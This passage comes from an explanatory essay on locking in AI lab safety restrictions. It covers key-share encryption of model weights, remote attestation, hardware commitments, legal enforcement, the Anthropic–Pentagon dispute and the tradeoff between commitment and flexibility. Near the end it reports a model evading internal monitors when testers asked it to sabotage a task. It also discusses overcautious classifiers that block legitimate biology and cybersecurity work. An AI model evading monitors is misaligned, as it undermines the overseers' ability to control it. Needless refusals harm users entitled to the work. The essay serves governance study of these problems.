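4. Each holder's computer compares the report with a list of approved versions. If it finds a match, it sends its share to the chip in encrypted form.
5. The chip rebuilds the key and decrypts the weights in memory that even the server's administrator can't read.

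The holders would need to approve each new software version only once, and their computers could then handle thousands of restarts. If an executive set up a second service without the classifier, that service couldn't open the weights file.

The protected memory in the last step is a form of confidential computing. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that labs should adopt this technology next, though it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. They wanted it to protect weights from thieves, but if people outside the lab held the keys, the same hardware could also keep the weights from the lab's own management.

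The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the method for splitting the key in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). It uses the same kind of curve as a threshold signature. Suppose the key is 42, and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 97. The system picks two random numbers, here 15 and 7, and gives holder number *z* the share 42 + 15*z* + 7*z*²:

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
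| Share | 64 | 3 | 53 | 20 | 1 |

The first three holders can recover the key, 42, by calculating 3 × 64 − 3 × 3 + 53 = 236 and taking the remainder after division by 97. Any other three can do the same with different multipliers. If the third holder refuses, the first two know only that the key is 183 plus the missing share, again taking the remainder. That share could be any number from 0 to 96, and each would give a different key, so they have learned nothing about the key. A real key would have almost 80 digits. Whoever calculates the shares sees the whole key, so this step should also happen inside a protected chip.

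### Who should hold the shares?

A three-of-five rule binds the lab only if the lab holds fewer than three shares. With two shares, it still needs just one cooperative outsider. Suppose each outsider has a 10% chance of giving in to a bad request and a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency, independently of the others:

| Shares the lab holds | Outsiders it needs | Chance that enough give in | Chance that too few are reachable |
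|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 of 3 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 5% | 0.4% |
| 0 | 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |

It seems reasonable for the lab to keep one share or none, since the added risk of an outage is small. Outsiders with three shares could rebuild the key without the lab, but they would also need the encrypted weights, which the lab keeps. As with approvers inside a lab, the figures are too optimistic if the same pressure can sway several holders. Five organizations that all depend on the lab's money might give in together, and a government could order every holder in its territory to hand over a share.

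### Apple's destroyed cards

Apple has gone further and permanently given up the power to change one of its own security controls. It keeps backups of users' passwords behind hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant computers that store keys. Users recover their passwords by entering a passcode, and the modules destroy the backup record after ten wrong guesses. According to the *Apple Platform Security* guide, Apple destroyed the administrator cards that would have let it change these rules. Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, told the Black Hat conference in 2016 that the company had put the cards through a blender. Any attempt to alter the modules' software makes them delete their key, according to the same guide.

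If Apple's account is right, staff couldn't allow a million guesses on those modules even if a government or Apple's chief executive ordered them to. Apple could accept this restriction because losing a key does little damage. Most users still have the passwords on their devices and can make a new backup. But Apple could still buy new modules, set looser rules and store future backups there, and it writes the software on the phone where people type their passcodes. Users also have to trust Apple's claim that no spare cards survived.

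A lab could copy Apple by making it a permanent rule that its weights load only alongside one particular classifier. But the lab couldn't then replace that classifier if someone found a serious flaw in it. Outside key holders could approve a better one, so requiring their approval probably suits AI models better than a permanent rule.

### Ways around the key

Encryption doesn't protect copies of the weights made earlier, and one forgotten copy would defeat the scheme. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart said that researchers at AI labs sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though this would probably become less common. A lab could create the key before training and have the training system encrypt every version it saves, but it still couldn't prove to outsiders that no other copy existed.

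Labs also keep making new versions of their models through fine-tuning, or further training. The key doesn't protect a new version's file unless the training system encrypts that file too. RAND notes that most uses of the weights don't require staff to read them freely, so researchers could do much of this work through software that never hands over the file. That wouldn't prevent distillation, in which a lab trains another model on the original's answers to millions of questions, without needing to read the original's weights. The copy is usually less capable.

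A lab that can't unlock one model can train another, because it still has the know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that know-how can't be isolated in a single file as weights can, and that people can pass some of it on in a brief conversation. Training is expensive, and RAND cites estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. But labs spend this money anyway and often release a new model within months, so a lock on a single model might not matter for long. To make the restriction last, the lab would have to put every successor under the same arrangement before release. Cryptography can't force it to do that, though a contract or a law might.

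Cryptography does make it harder to replace a holder who refuses. An administrator can remove a fired employee from an ordinary list of approvers, but a key share still works after its holder loses a job or a contract. An executive would need three existing shares to rebuild the key and issue new ones. This protection disappears if the lab secretly kept the original key or ever obtains the decrypted weights, because it could then encrypt them again and choose more compliant holders.

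### Losing the key

In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of cryptography experts, had to throw out its election because it couldn't count the votes. Counting them required all three parts of a key, each held by a different trustee, and one trustee had lost theirs. For the repeat election, the association decided to require only two of the three parts.

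A three-of-five rule can survive two lost shares, but losing a third would make the weights permanently unreadable. At SL5, RAND rules out any system for retrieving a lost key, presumably because an attacker could use it too. A lab that complied could lose a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that hospitals and banks relied on. Servers that had already decrypted the weights would keep working only until they restarted.

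If the lab kept a backup that it could open alone, it would no longer risk losing the model, but it could also run the model without the classifier. A better backup would be a second set of shares, given to different outside holders who agree to use them only after a public notice and a 30-day wait. All the holders should test their shares regularly. Servers need only three shares to start, so without these tests a missing share might go unnoticed until two more had disappeared.

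## What can people outside the lab verify or enforce?

Outside key holders can stop a lab from running its model without the classifier only if they can check which software a server is running. People without a key could make the same check. If they find that the lab has broken its promise, they need a law, a contract or a lawsuit to penalize the lab.

### How a server proves what it is running

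Remote attestation gives an outsider a signed statement about a server's software. It takes three steps:

1. As the server starts, a security chip hashes each piece of software before it runs, from the firmware to the main program. It combines each hash with the previous result, so a change to any piece changes the final value.
2. The outsider sends the server a random number. The chip signs this number together with the final value, using a secret key that never leaves the chip. The server can't reuse an old statement, because it would contain the wrong number.
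3. The outsider checks the signature with the chip maker's public key and looks for the final value in a published list of approved versions.

A lab could still attest one server and send requests to another. To prevent this, the protected software creates an encryption key pair when it starts, and the signed statement includes the public key. Anyone who encrypts a request with that key knows that only the software they have checked can read it.

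### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has used this method since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple lists the measurements of each version of its server software in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite, and it releases the software for researchers to inspect. Before an iPhone sends a request, it checks the servers' attestations and encrypts the request only for servers whose software is in the log. If Apple secretly installed a version that kept copies of people's requests, iPhones would not send requests to servers running it.

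Apple also left out the tools administrators normally use to log in to a running server. Requests pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address and makes it harder to steer one person's requests to a compromised machine. Users still have to trust Apple a good deal, because it designs the chips and writes the phone software that does the checking.

Apple's system works partly because the phone's owner benefits from the check, whereas a bioweapons classifier mostly protects other people. Someone who wants help with a pathogen would welcome a server without the classifier, and a hospital that checks its own requests learns nothing about anyone else's. A lab that copied Apple's design would therefore need someone other than its users to do the checking, such as the outside key holders or an evaluator with access to every server.

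### What attestation could prove about the classifier

To check the promise to run a bioweapons classifier on all general traffic, an evaluator could confirm that a particular server runs an approved program that sends every answer through the classifier. If the lab includes its settings in the measurement, the evaluator could also confirm that the cutoff is 0.50 and that no rule exempts high-spending customers. But if the server loads its list of exempt customers after it starts, the measurement won't cover that list.

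Attestation can't show that the classifier works well, so somebody still has to test each version before approving it. A lab can't publish its classifier the way Apple publishes its server software, because attackers would practice their attacks on it. The lab could instead publish the classifier's hash and let a few evaluators examine the classifier.

A statement about one server also doesn't show what happens on others. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to address this called compute accounting. The lab collects signed records of all the work its chips did and shows that the total nearly matches what the chips could have done, which leaves little capacity for running a hidden service.

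The records have to account for nearly all of the lab's chip-hours. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips, or 2.4 million chip-hours a day, and each chip can produce 100 answers an hour. The model's 50 million daily answers take up about a fifth of that capacity. If the records cover 99% of the chip-hours, the missing 1% could still produce 2.4 million answers a day without the classifier. The evaluator also has to know how many chips the lab has. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras. The paper is about agreements between countries, but a lab could invite inspectors on the same terms.

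An outside evaluator can trust the machine's signed statements only if the security chip keeps its key secret. The lab or its cloud provider houses the machine, so it could try to extract the key and sign false statements with it. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack protected hardware, so an evaluator should stop accepting statements from versions with known flaws.

### Safety tests that keep both sides' secrets

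A lab that sees a safety test in advance can train its model to pass it, and an evaluator who receives a copy of the model's weights could leak them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses attestation to avoid both problems. The evaluator encrypts its test, the lab encrypts its model, and each checks the software on a protected server before sending its file there. The server runs the test and signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test. The signed statement then goes into a public log. Customers who later use the model on a protected server can get proof that it is the model that earned that score.

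Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, using 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. Amazon's protected servers had limited memory and no graphics processors, the chips that usually run AI models, so the researchers had to compress the model.

| | Compressed model on a protected server | Full model on an ordinary graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
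| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Speed (tokens, or word fragments, per second) | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The protected server cost about 48 times as much per token, mostly because it lacked a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect suitable processors to reduce this to about five times. That might be acceptable for a test of a few thousand prompts, but probably not for all of a lab's traffic. The largest models also need several graphics processors at once, and protected computing didn't support that in 2025.

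An evaluator could use the same method to send a secret set of harmful requests through the model and classifier together, then publish only the share that got through. The lab couldn't tune the classifier to block just those requests, because nobody at the lab would see them.

### Telling models apart from their answers

People outside a company can test its model's answers even if they can't inspect its servers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested 31 services that sell access to Llama models. They gave the same prompts to each service and to a copy of the model running Meta's published weights, then used a statistical test to judge whether both sets of answers came from the same model. The answers from 11 services didn't match. Those companies may have compressed the model to save money, but the test doesn't show why the answers differ.

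In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that tests for whether a company has substituted a different model need many queries and often fail when the two models are very similar. They favored protected hardware instead.

The method also needs a trusted original for comparison, but labs like Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the weights of their best models. Even an evaluator with a copy would have to send harmful test requests from accounts the lab doesn't recognize to find out whether the classifier is running.

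### A rule the chip's owner can't revoke

Outsiders can use attestation to check what a lab is running today, but the lab can change it tomorrow. Petrie and colleagues propose hardware that could also hold a lab to a rule for a fixed period. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in or out and can block it. An attempt to open the enclosure would wipe the chip's secret keys and could also permanently disable the chip.

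The chip's owner could make a "binding commitment" by setting a rule with an expiry date. Until that date nobody, including the owner, could revoke the rule, and the chip could prove to others that it was in force. Suppose that on January 1 a lab sets a 90-day rule that its chips will run its model only with the bioweapons classifier, and promises to renew the rule at least 30 days before it expires.

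| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 1 | The rule takes effect |
| February 10 | An executive wants the classifier off for a launch, but the chips won't run the model without it |
| March 2 | The lab's deadline for renewing the rule |
| April 1 | The rule expires if the lab hasn't renewed it |

Everyone can see whether the lab renewed, though the hardware doesn't force it to. If the lab doesn't renew by March 2, regulators and customers have 30 days to object while the classifier is still on.

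The executive could try renting ordinary chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest a rule to prevent this too: a model could leave the chip only in encrypted form, for other approved chips to decrypt. Like encryption with outside keys, this wouldn't cover earlier copies. Chips can also enforce only rules they can check. A chip can confirm that a certain classifier scored an answer, but it can't determine whether an exempt customer is really a vaccine laboratory.

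This hardware was still a proposal in 2025. Petrie and colleagues thought that strong physical security and sophisticated checks could take several years to develop, but Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tampering, privacy, cost and the time needed for large-scale production among the unsolved problems.

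Inspectors would also need to monitor the factories. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, calculate that if inspectors tested one in every thousand finished devices, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 sabotaged devices.

But these estimates assume that the cheater might be a national government. A lab trying to meet a launch date has far fewer resources and would find it hard to corrupt a chip factory. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to combine existing protected computing with custom network hardware, tamper-evident seals and cameras. A similar system may be enough to hold a company to its commitments.

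### What the law requires

Governments can also punish a lab for a false promise without any new hardware. The main laws for this are California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Companies can also sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the safety framework | Publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days | Similar to California | Send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a log of what changed and why |
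| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who manage catastrophic risks, and an anonymous internal channel | No special protection beyond general labor law | General EU whistleblower law, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 |
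| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A lab whose framework promises a bioweapons classifier would therefore break the law by switching it off in secret. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about how well a lab is following its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

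A lab may still drop the promise openly, because SB 53 doesn't require anyone's approval. The 30-day deadline for publishing its reasons also starts only when the change is made. A lab could therefore rewrite its framework and switch off the classifier on launch day, then publish its reasons four weeks later. A time lock would give people those four weeks' notice before the change.

California's maximum fine is also small compared with the cost of training a new model. The EU could impose far larger fines, and a company that operates in both places has to consider both penalties.

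President Trump has tried to weaken the state laws. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to override many of them. The order can't override a state law by itself, but Congress could.

### Who may report a broken promise

SB 53's whistleblower rules are better suited than its fines to dealing with pressure from company leaders. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report a serious danger or a violation. Officers and directors receive these reports at least once a quarter, but the company may not have to show a report to an officer or director accused in it. An engineer can therefore report the chief executive to the board without necessarily going through the chief executive.

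The special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the safeguards team would probably qualify, but the deployment engineer who switched off the classifier might not. However, California's general whistleblower law also protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities.

SB 53's protection also depends on whom the employee tells. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. It doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR, even though an evaluator may be the first person to ask why the number of blocked requests has fallen.

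### How OpenAI may change its framework

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, its executive leadership or any of five senior officers, including the heads of safety systems and preparedness, can propose a change to the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates are necessary. The nonprofit's safety committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for OpenAI's models in the EU, receive material changes "for oversight". The framework doesn't say that either body has to approve them.

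A lab can avoid this process if the promise in its framework is vague enough. In its framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" that fit each model's capabilities. It mentions classifiers only among the tools for deciding whether a model needs more protection, and doesn't promise to run any particular one. OpenAI could probably raise a classifier's cutoff without changing the framework, so it would have no change to publish.

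OpenAI names a less detailed document than its Preparedness Framework as its official framework under California's law, so the duty to comply seems to apply to the vaguer text. Anthropic's promise to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first ones is easier to enforce because it is specific enough for a violation to be clear. But if regulators punish only broken promises, company lawyers have a good reason to remove specific ones.

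EU rules partly close this gap, because they also cover reports on individual models. OpenAI says it will update a model's report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Removing a bioweapons classifier should meet that condition. For its most capable models, OpenAI will also decide every six months whether the report needs updating. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, which could be true even if someone had removed the classifier.

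### Promises to investors

A company that sells shares to the public must also tell investors the truth, so US securities law covers the safety statements in Anthropic's S-1, the document it filed in 2026 before selling shares. If an S-1 contains an important false statement, people who bought the shares can sue the company even if the mistake was honest. The directors and the executives who signed it can be personally liable unless they show that they investigated properly. A chief executive might therefore hesitate to sign a false description of a safety risk, even one they can accept without anyone's approval.

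Employees also have a stronger reason to speak up. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million, and federal law bars companies from retaliating against people who report to the SEC.

These rules protect investors, though, so a false statement has to be important to them. Investors may not mind losing a classifier, and removing a safeguard that annoys customers might even raise profits. Shareholders usually can't recover any money unless the share price fell. Courts also tend to dismiss lawsuits over general claims, such as a company's commitment to safety. A company can warn in its S-1 that it may change its safety policies at any time, which makes it harder to claim that a later change misled anyone.

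A court could test the claim "we run this classifier on all general traffic" much more easily than "we take safety seriously". As with safety frameworks, a cautious lawyer would therefore choose the vaguer statement.

### What Anthropic refused the Pentagon

Some outsiders want labs to remove restrictions. In fall 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions for the military but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do in mass surveillance.

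On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions.

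Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic in August. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the first law. In Washington, an appeals court refused in April to suspend the "supply chain risk" label under the second law. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the court contrasted a "relatively contained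 risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing military technology during a war.

On September 25 the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's political views. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that favored the president.

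The two courts drew opposite conclusions from Anthropic's control over its model. Judge Lin noted that the two limits were "purely contractual". Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically, see how the military used Claude, or alter or shut down a model once it was in the military's systems. That helped Anthropic in court, because a company can't sabotage a system it can't access, but it also meant that the limits depended on the military keeping its word. The appeals court pointed to restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk.

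A lab that makes a restriction technically enforceable may look less trustworthy to a customer who objects to it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon by arguing that the military faces uncertainty if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of an essential tool. That's a reasonable worry for a commander who needs a system to work during an operation. But the Pentagon could have bought from another company. Lin agreed it was free to do so, and Anthropic had offered to help.

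Anthropic kept the two limits even though, by its own evidence, it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. That is much stronger evidence of its leaders' intentions than a policy document, but it doesn't show that the contract would have protected anyone if those leaders had wavered. The parties to a contract can agree to change it, and the Americans whom the surveillance limit protects weren't parties. If Anthropic had given in during the private negotiations, those Americans might never have found out.

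### OpenAI's safety stack

OpenAI says it has the same two limits and a better way to enforce them. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* gives three reasons: the models run only in the cloud, not on military devices; OpenAI keeps its own "safety stack" of protections running; and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. If the Pentagon asked for something forbidden, a classifier could block it or an employee might notice.

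This is an advantage over Anthropic's arrangement, in which the company could neither see nor stop a violation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless called the safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. Other critics have explained their doubts in more detail.

OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allows it to use the models for "all lawful purposes" but explicitly bars unconstrained monitoring of Americans' private information. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* points out that it's unclear whether OpenAI may block a lawful use that crosses one of the company's limits. It quotes Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts, who asks, "If the safety stack blocks a lawful use, which provision controls?" Transformer also expects the Pentagon could jailbreak the protections fairly easily.

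The meaning of "lawful" could also change. The contract refers to existing laws and Pentagon policies, and a critic quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) said that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the Pentagon from changing those policies. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* adds that current law already has wide loopholes on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI's head of national security replied that the company meant the law as it stood when the contract was signed. If the contract clearly says this, it would answer the objection about future changes but not the one about loopholes.

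Public criticism had some effect. Within days Altman asked the Pentagon to rework the deal, and the two sides added protections against surveillance, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Altman later admitted the original deal had been "rushed".

Lawfare notes that OpenAI hasn't published the full agreement or said what type of contract it is. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the agreement lets OpenAI use the safety stack to block something the Pentagon wants to do, or check whether the stack is running. OpenAI could settle the first question by publishing the clause on which side prevails. To answer the second, an evaluator with a security clearance could check the servers' attestations and report only whether the approved classifiers were on.

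## When is it a mistake to make a restriction hard to change?

A lab can lock in a bad rule as firmly as a good one. If its classifier turns out to block vaccine research while missing most dangerous requests, outside key holders and a 90-day lock will keep the classifier running. Anthropic made a broader version of this argument in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

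### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Anthropic expected its original policy to pressure its own staff, who would have to finish the safeguards before launching a model. It also hoped that when a model reached a dangerous level, the evidence would persuade rivals and governments to act. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better classifiers, but the evidence was too ambiguous to make a strong case to anyone else. For example, the company supported a large laboratory trial on biological risk, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

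The safeguards for later levels also looked impossible for one company to achieve. They might have had to stop the most capable state hackers, which RAND thought no lab could do in 2024. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining those safeguards to be easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

Anthropic also thought that pausing alone could do harm. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the new policy's warning that one developer pausing while others carried on without strong protections could result in "a world that is less safe". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

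This argument is much stronger for a promise to stop training than for a promise to run a classifier. A lab that keeps its classifier on can still compete. If its model is better than its rivals', an attacker can't get the same help elsewhere, whatever safeguards the rivals use.

A strict rule can also bias the assessments that trigger it. If concluding that a model is dangerous means stopping work for years, staff have a strong reason to conclude that it isn't. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supported the change, thought the old approach had distorted incentives and judgment in this way. A technical lock could make this worse, because an executive who can't switch off a classifier may pressure the people who decide whether the model needs one.

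### What critics thought Anthropic had promised

Many people had understood the old promise as unconditional. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects much of the argument that followed. Habryka said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Evan Hubinger, an employee, had told a skeptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the skeptic evidently hadn't read the policy. After the change, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy made clear where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them.

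The old policy did allow Anthropic to revise it, and to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. That exception depended on what a rival did, as Mowshowitz points out, but under the new policy Anthropic may cross a threshold first.

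Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, objected that the point of a commitment is that people can rely on it when conditions are unfavorable. He also said Anthropic and its staff had used the policy to dismiss critics and to recruit people worried about safety. Thomas partly agreed. He wrote that the policy had played some role in recruitment, and that he and many other employees had shown poor judgment by making it sound more ironclad than it was. He added that the early versions never made clear what a "commitment" meant, and that staff had been discussing something like the new policy since January 2025.

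Another employee, Sam Bowman, said Anthropic was trying to work out which firm commitments would do the most good now that governments were less willing to act. Habryka replied that a commitment isn't firm if the company is still experimenting with it.

Even so, few of these critics wanted the policy to be impossible to change. Habryka called the old version "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he wanted people to hold the company accountable for breaking its word. Mowshowitz gave the company credit for announcing the change before breaking the old rule. Much of the damage came from overselling the promise. If a lab wants to be able to back out of a promise, it should say so before people take jobs or hold off on regulation because of it.

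Flexibility also carries a less obvious risk. Chris Painter of METR worried that without thresholds that can halt work, danger might rise so gradually that no single moment would cause alarm.

### When is a lock worth its cost?

Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for Anthropic's change, argued that labs don't yet know enough to choose binding commitments wisely. The economics paper *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), by Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos, examines a similar problem in household saving. It considers someone who expects to be tempted to overspend but may also genuinely need the money. Locking all of it away would prevent both kinds of spending. An exception for genuine needs wouldn't help if nobody else could verify them, because the person could claim one whenever they were tempted.

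An executive who says that a classifier blocks too much useful research may be right, or may just want to launch. Suppose that running the classifier is worth 60 points to the public, and that the research it blocks is worth between 0 and 100 points, with every value equally likely. The lab should drop the classifier only if the blocked research is worth more than 60 points. But if the launch gives the executive an extra reason to drop it, worth *t* points, the executive will do so whenever the blocked research is worth more than 60 − *t*.

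Without a lock, the lab makes a mistake when the cost falls between 60 − *t* and 60, and its average loss is *t*²/200. With a complete lock, it makes a mistake when the cost is above 60, and its average loss is 40²/200, or 8 points.

| Temptation (*t*) | Possible cost of the classifier | Average loss without a lock | Average loss with a lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 to 100 | 2 | 8 |
| 50 | 0 to 100 | 12.5 | 8 |
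| 20 | 0 to 70 | 2.9 | 0.7 |

The lock becomes the better choice if the temptation rises to 50, or if the lab already knows that the cost can't exceed 70. A lab therefore has more reason to lock a safeguard it has run for years than a threshold for a danger nobody has measured yet. The lab can also let a trusted outsider check the executive's claim, so that the lock can include an exception for genuine problems.

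Amador and colleagues found that the best rule is often to set a minimum amount the person must save and let them do as they like with the rest. A lab could similarly lock in the minimum share of harmful test requests its classifier must block, and remain free to use any classifier that meets that standard. Anthropic's promise to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first ones takes this form.

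Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with an overcautious biology classifier. If Anthropic had locked that software for a year, biologists would have had to wait until the following June for the better version that arrived in August. If it had instead locked only a minimum standard for catching harmful requests, Anthropic could have released the new version as soon as tests showed that it met the standard.

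Such improvements matter because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one biology request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier blocks 99% of those along with 5% of legitimate requests. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 dangerous ones and almost 50,000 legitimate ones. Cutting the false alarms by 85% would let about 42,000 more legitimate requests through without reducing protection. But the minimum is only as good as the test used to check it, so somebody has to keep adding new attack methods to that test.

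### Changes that can't wait

A model that gives 50 million answers a day will give about two million in the hour it takes to find three approvers for a fix. If someone has published a way around the classifier, the model will give those answers before the fix is approved. If a faulty update has made the classifier block everything, customers will lose about that many answers.

Safeguards can also hinder people who are trying to prevent harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that extra checks on its new model might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. The company expected the safeguards to disrupt work more at launch than it ultimately intended, and planned to keep adjusting them. If such safeguards were locked for 90 days, a hospital under cyberattack might have to wait for the lock to expire before the model could help.

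An emergency override would allow a quick change, but an executive could use it to get around the restriction. The usual answer is an asymmetric rule, under which one person may tighten a restriction but several must agree to loosen it. Pressure before a launch is mostly to loosen restrictions, so the rule causes delay mainly where delay is useful. Loosening a restriction by mistake can also do more lasting harm than tightening one, since a needless block may waste an hour of customers' work but nobody can take back instructions for a weapon.

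OpenAI adopted something similar for its research in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company's monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams if it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, so they don't have to prove that anything is wrong before pausing. OpenAI doesn't say who must agree before the activity resumes, though that is the decision an impatient executive would try to influence.

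Making restrictions easy to tighten leads to more false alarms. If ten engineers each have a 5% chance of needlessly shutting down a service in a given month, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them will. Shutdowns could expire automatically after a day or two, but that might reopen a real security hole. It would be safer to require the approvers to vote by a deadline and keep the service shut down until enough of them agree to restore it.

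If restrictions are too hard to loosen, people may hesitate to tighten them. For example, Anthropic might have waited for stronger evidence before switching on Claude Opus 4's classifiers if switching them off had required signatures from several outside organizations.

### Changes that tighten and loosen at once

The asymmetric rule works only if people can tell whether a change strengthens or weakens a restriction. Suppose a new classifier blocks 97% of harmful test requests, up from 95%, but blocks only 88% of those about toxins, down from 96%. Although the average has improved, the model will now give more help to someone who wants to make a toxin.

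If the lab treats a lower score in any category as a loosening, most routine updates could need full approval. Suppose it tests 20 categories, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking worse through random variation. A new classifier that is just as good as the old one would then have a 64% chance of scoring lower in at least one category (1 − 0.95²⁰). To avoid this, the lab would have to ignore small drops and run enough tests to make large accidental drops rare.

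In an emergency, the lab could run both classifiers and block anything either one flags. Everything the old classifier blocked would stay blocked, so one person could safely add the new one. This would use more computing power and block more legitimate requests, but only until the approvers decided whether to remove the old classifier.

Taking a new model offline to tighten a restriction may send users back to an older model with weaker safeguards. When OpenAI tested jailbreaks meant to get its models to help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. But Astra is also the more capable hacker, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that it can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers ask it to sabotage a task. Replacing Astra with Sol would therefore reduce some risks and increase others.

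A lab could avoid most of these arguments by listing in advance what one person may do alone, such as blocking a type of request, canceling an exemption, or closing a route to the model without sending its traffic elsewhere. Any other change would need several approvals, even if the person proposing it called it a safety improvement.

### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

OpenAI's response to Astra is some evidence that a lab can act on a safety commitment without a technical lock. Much of the slowdown affected reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well.

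| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
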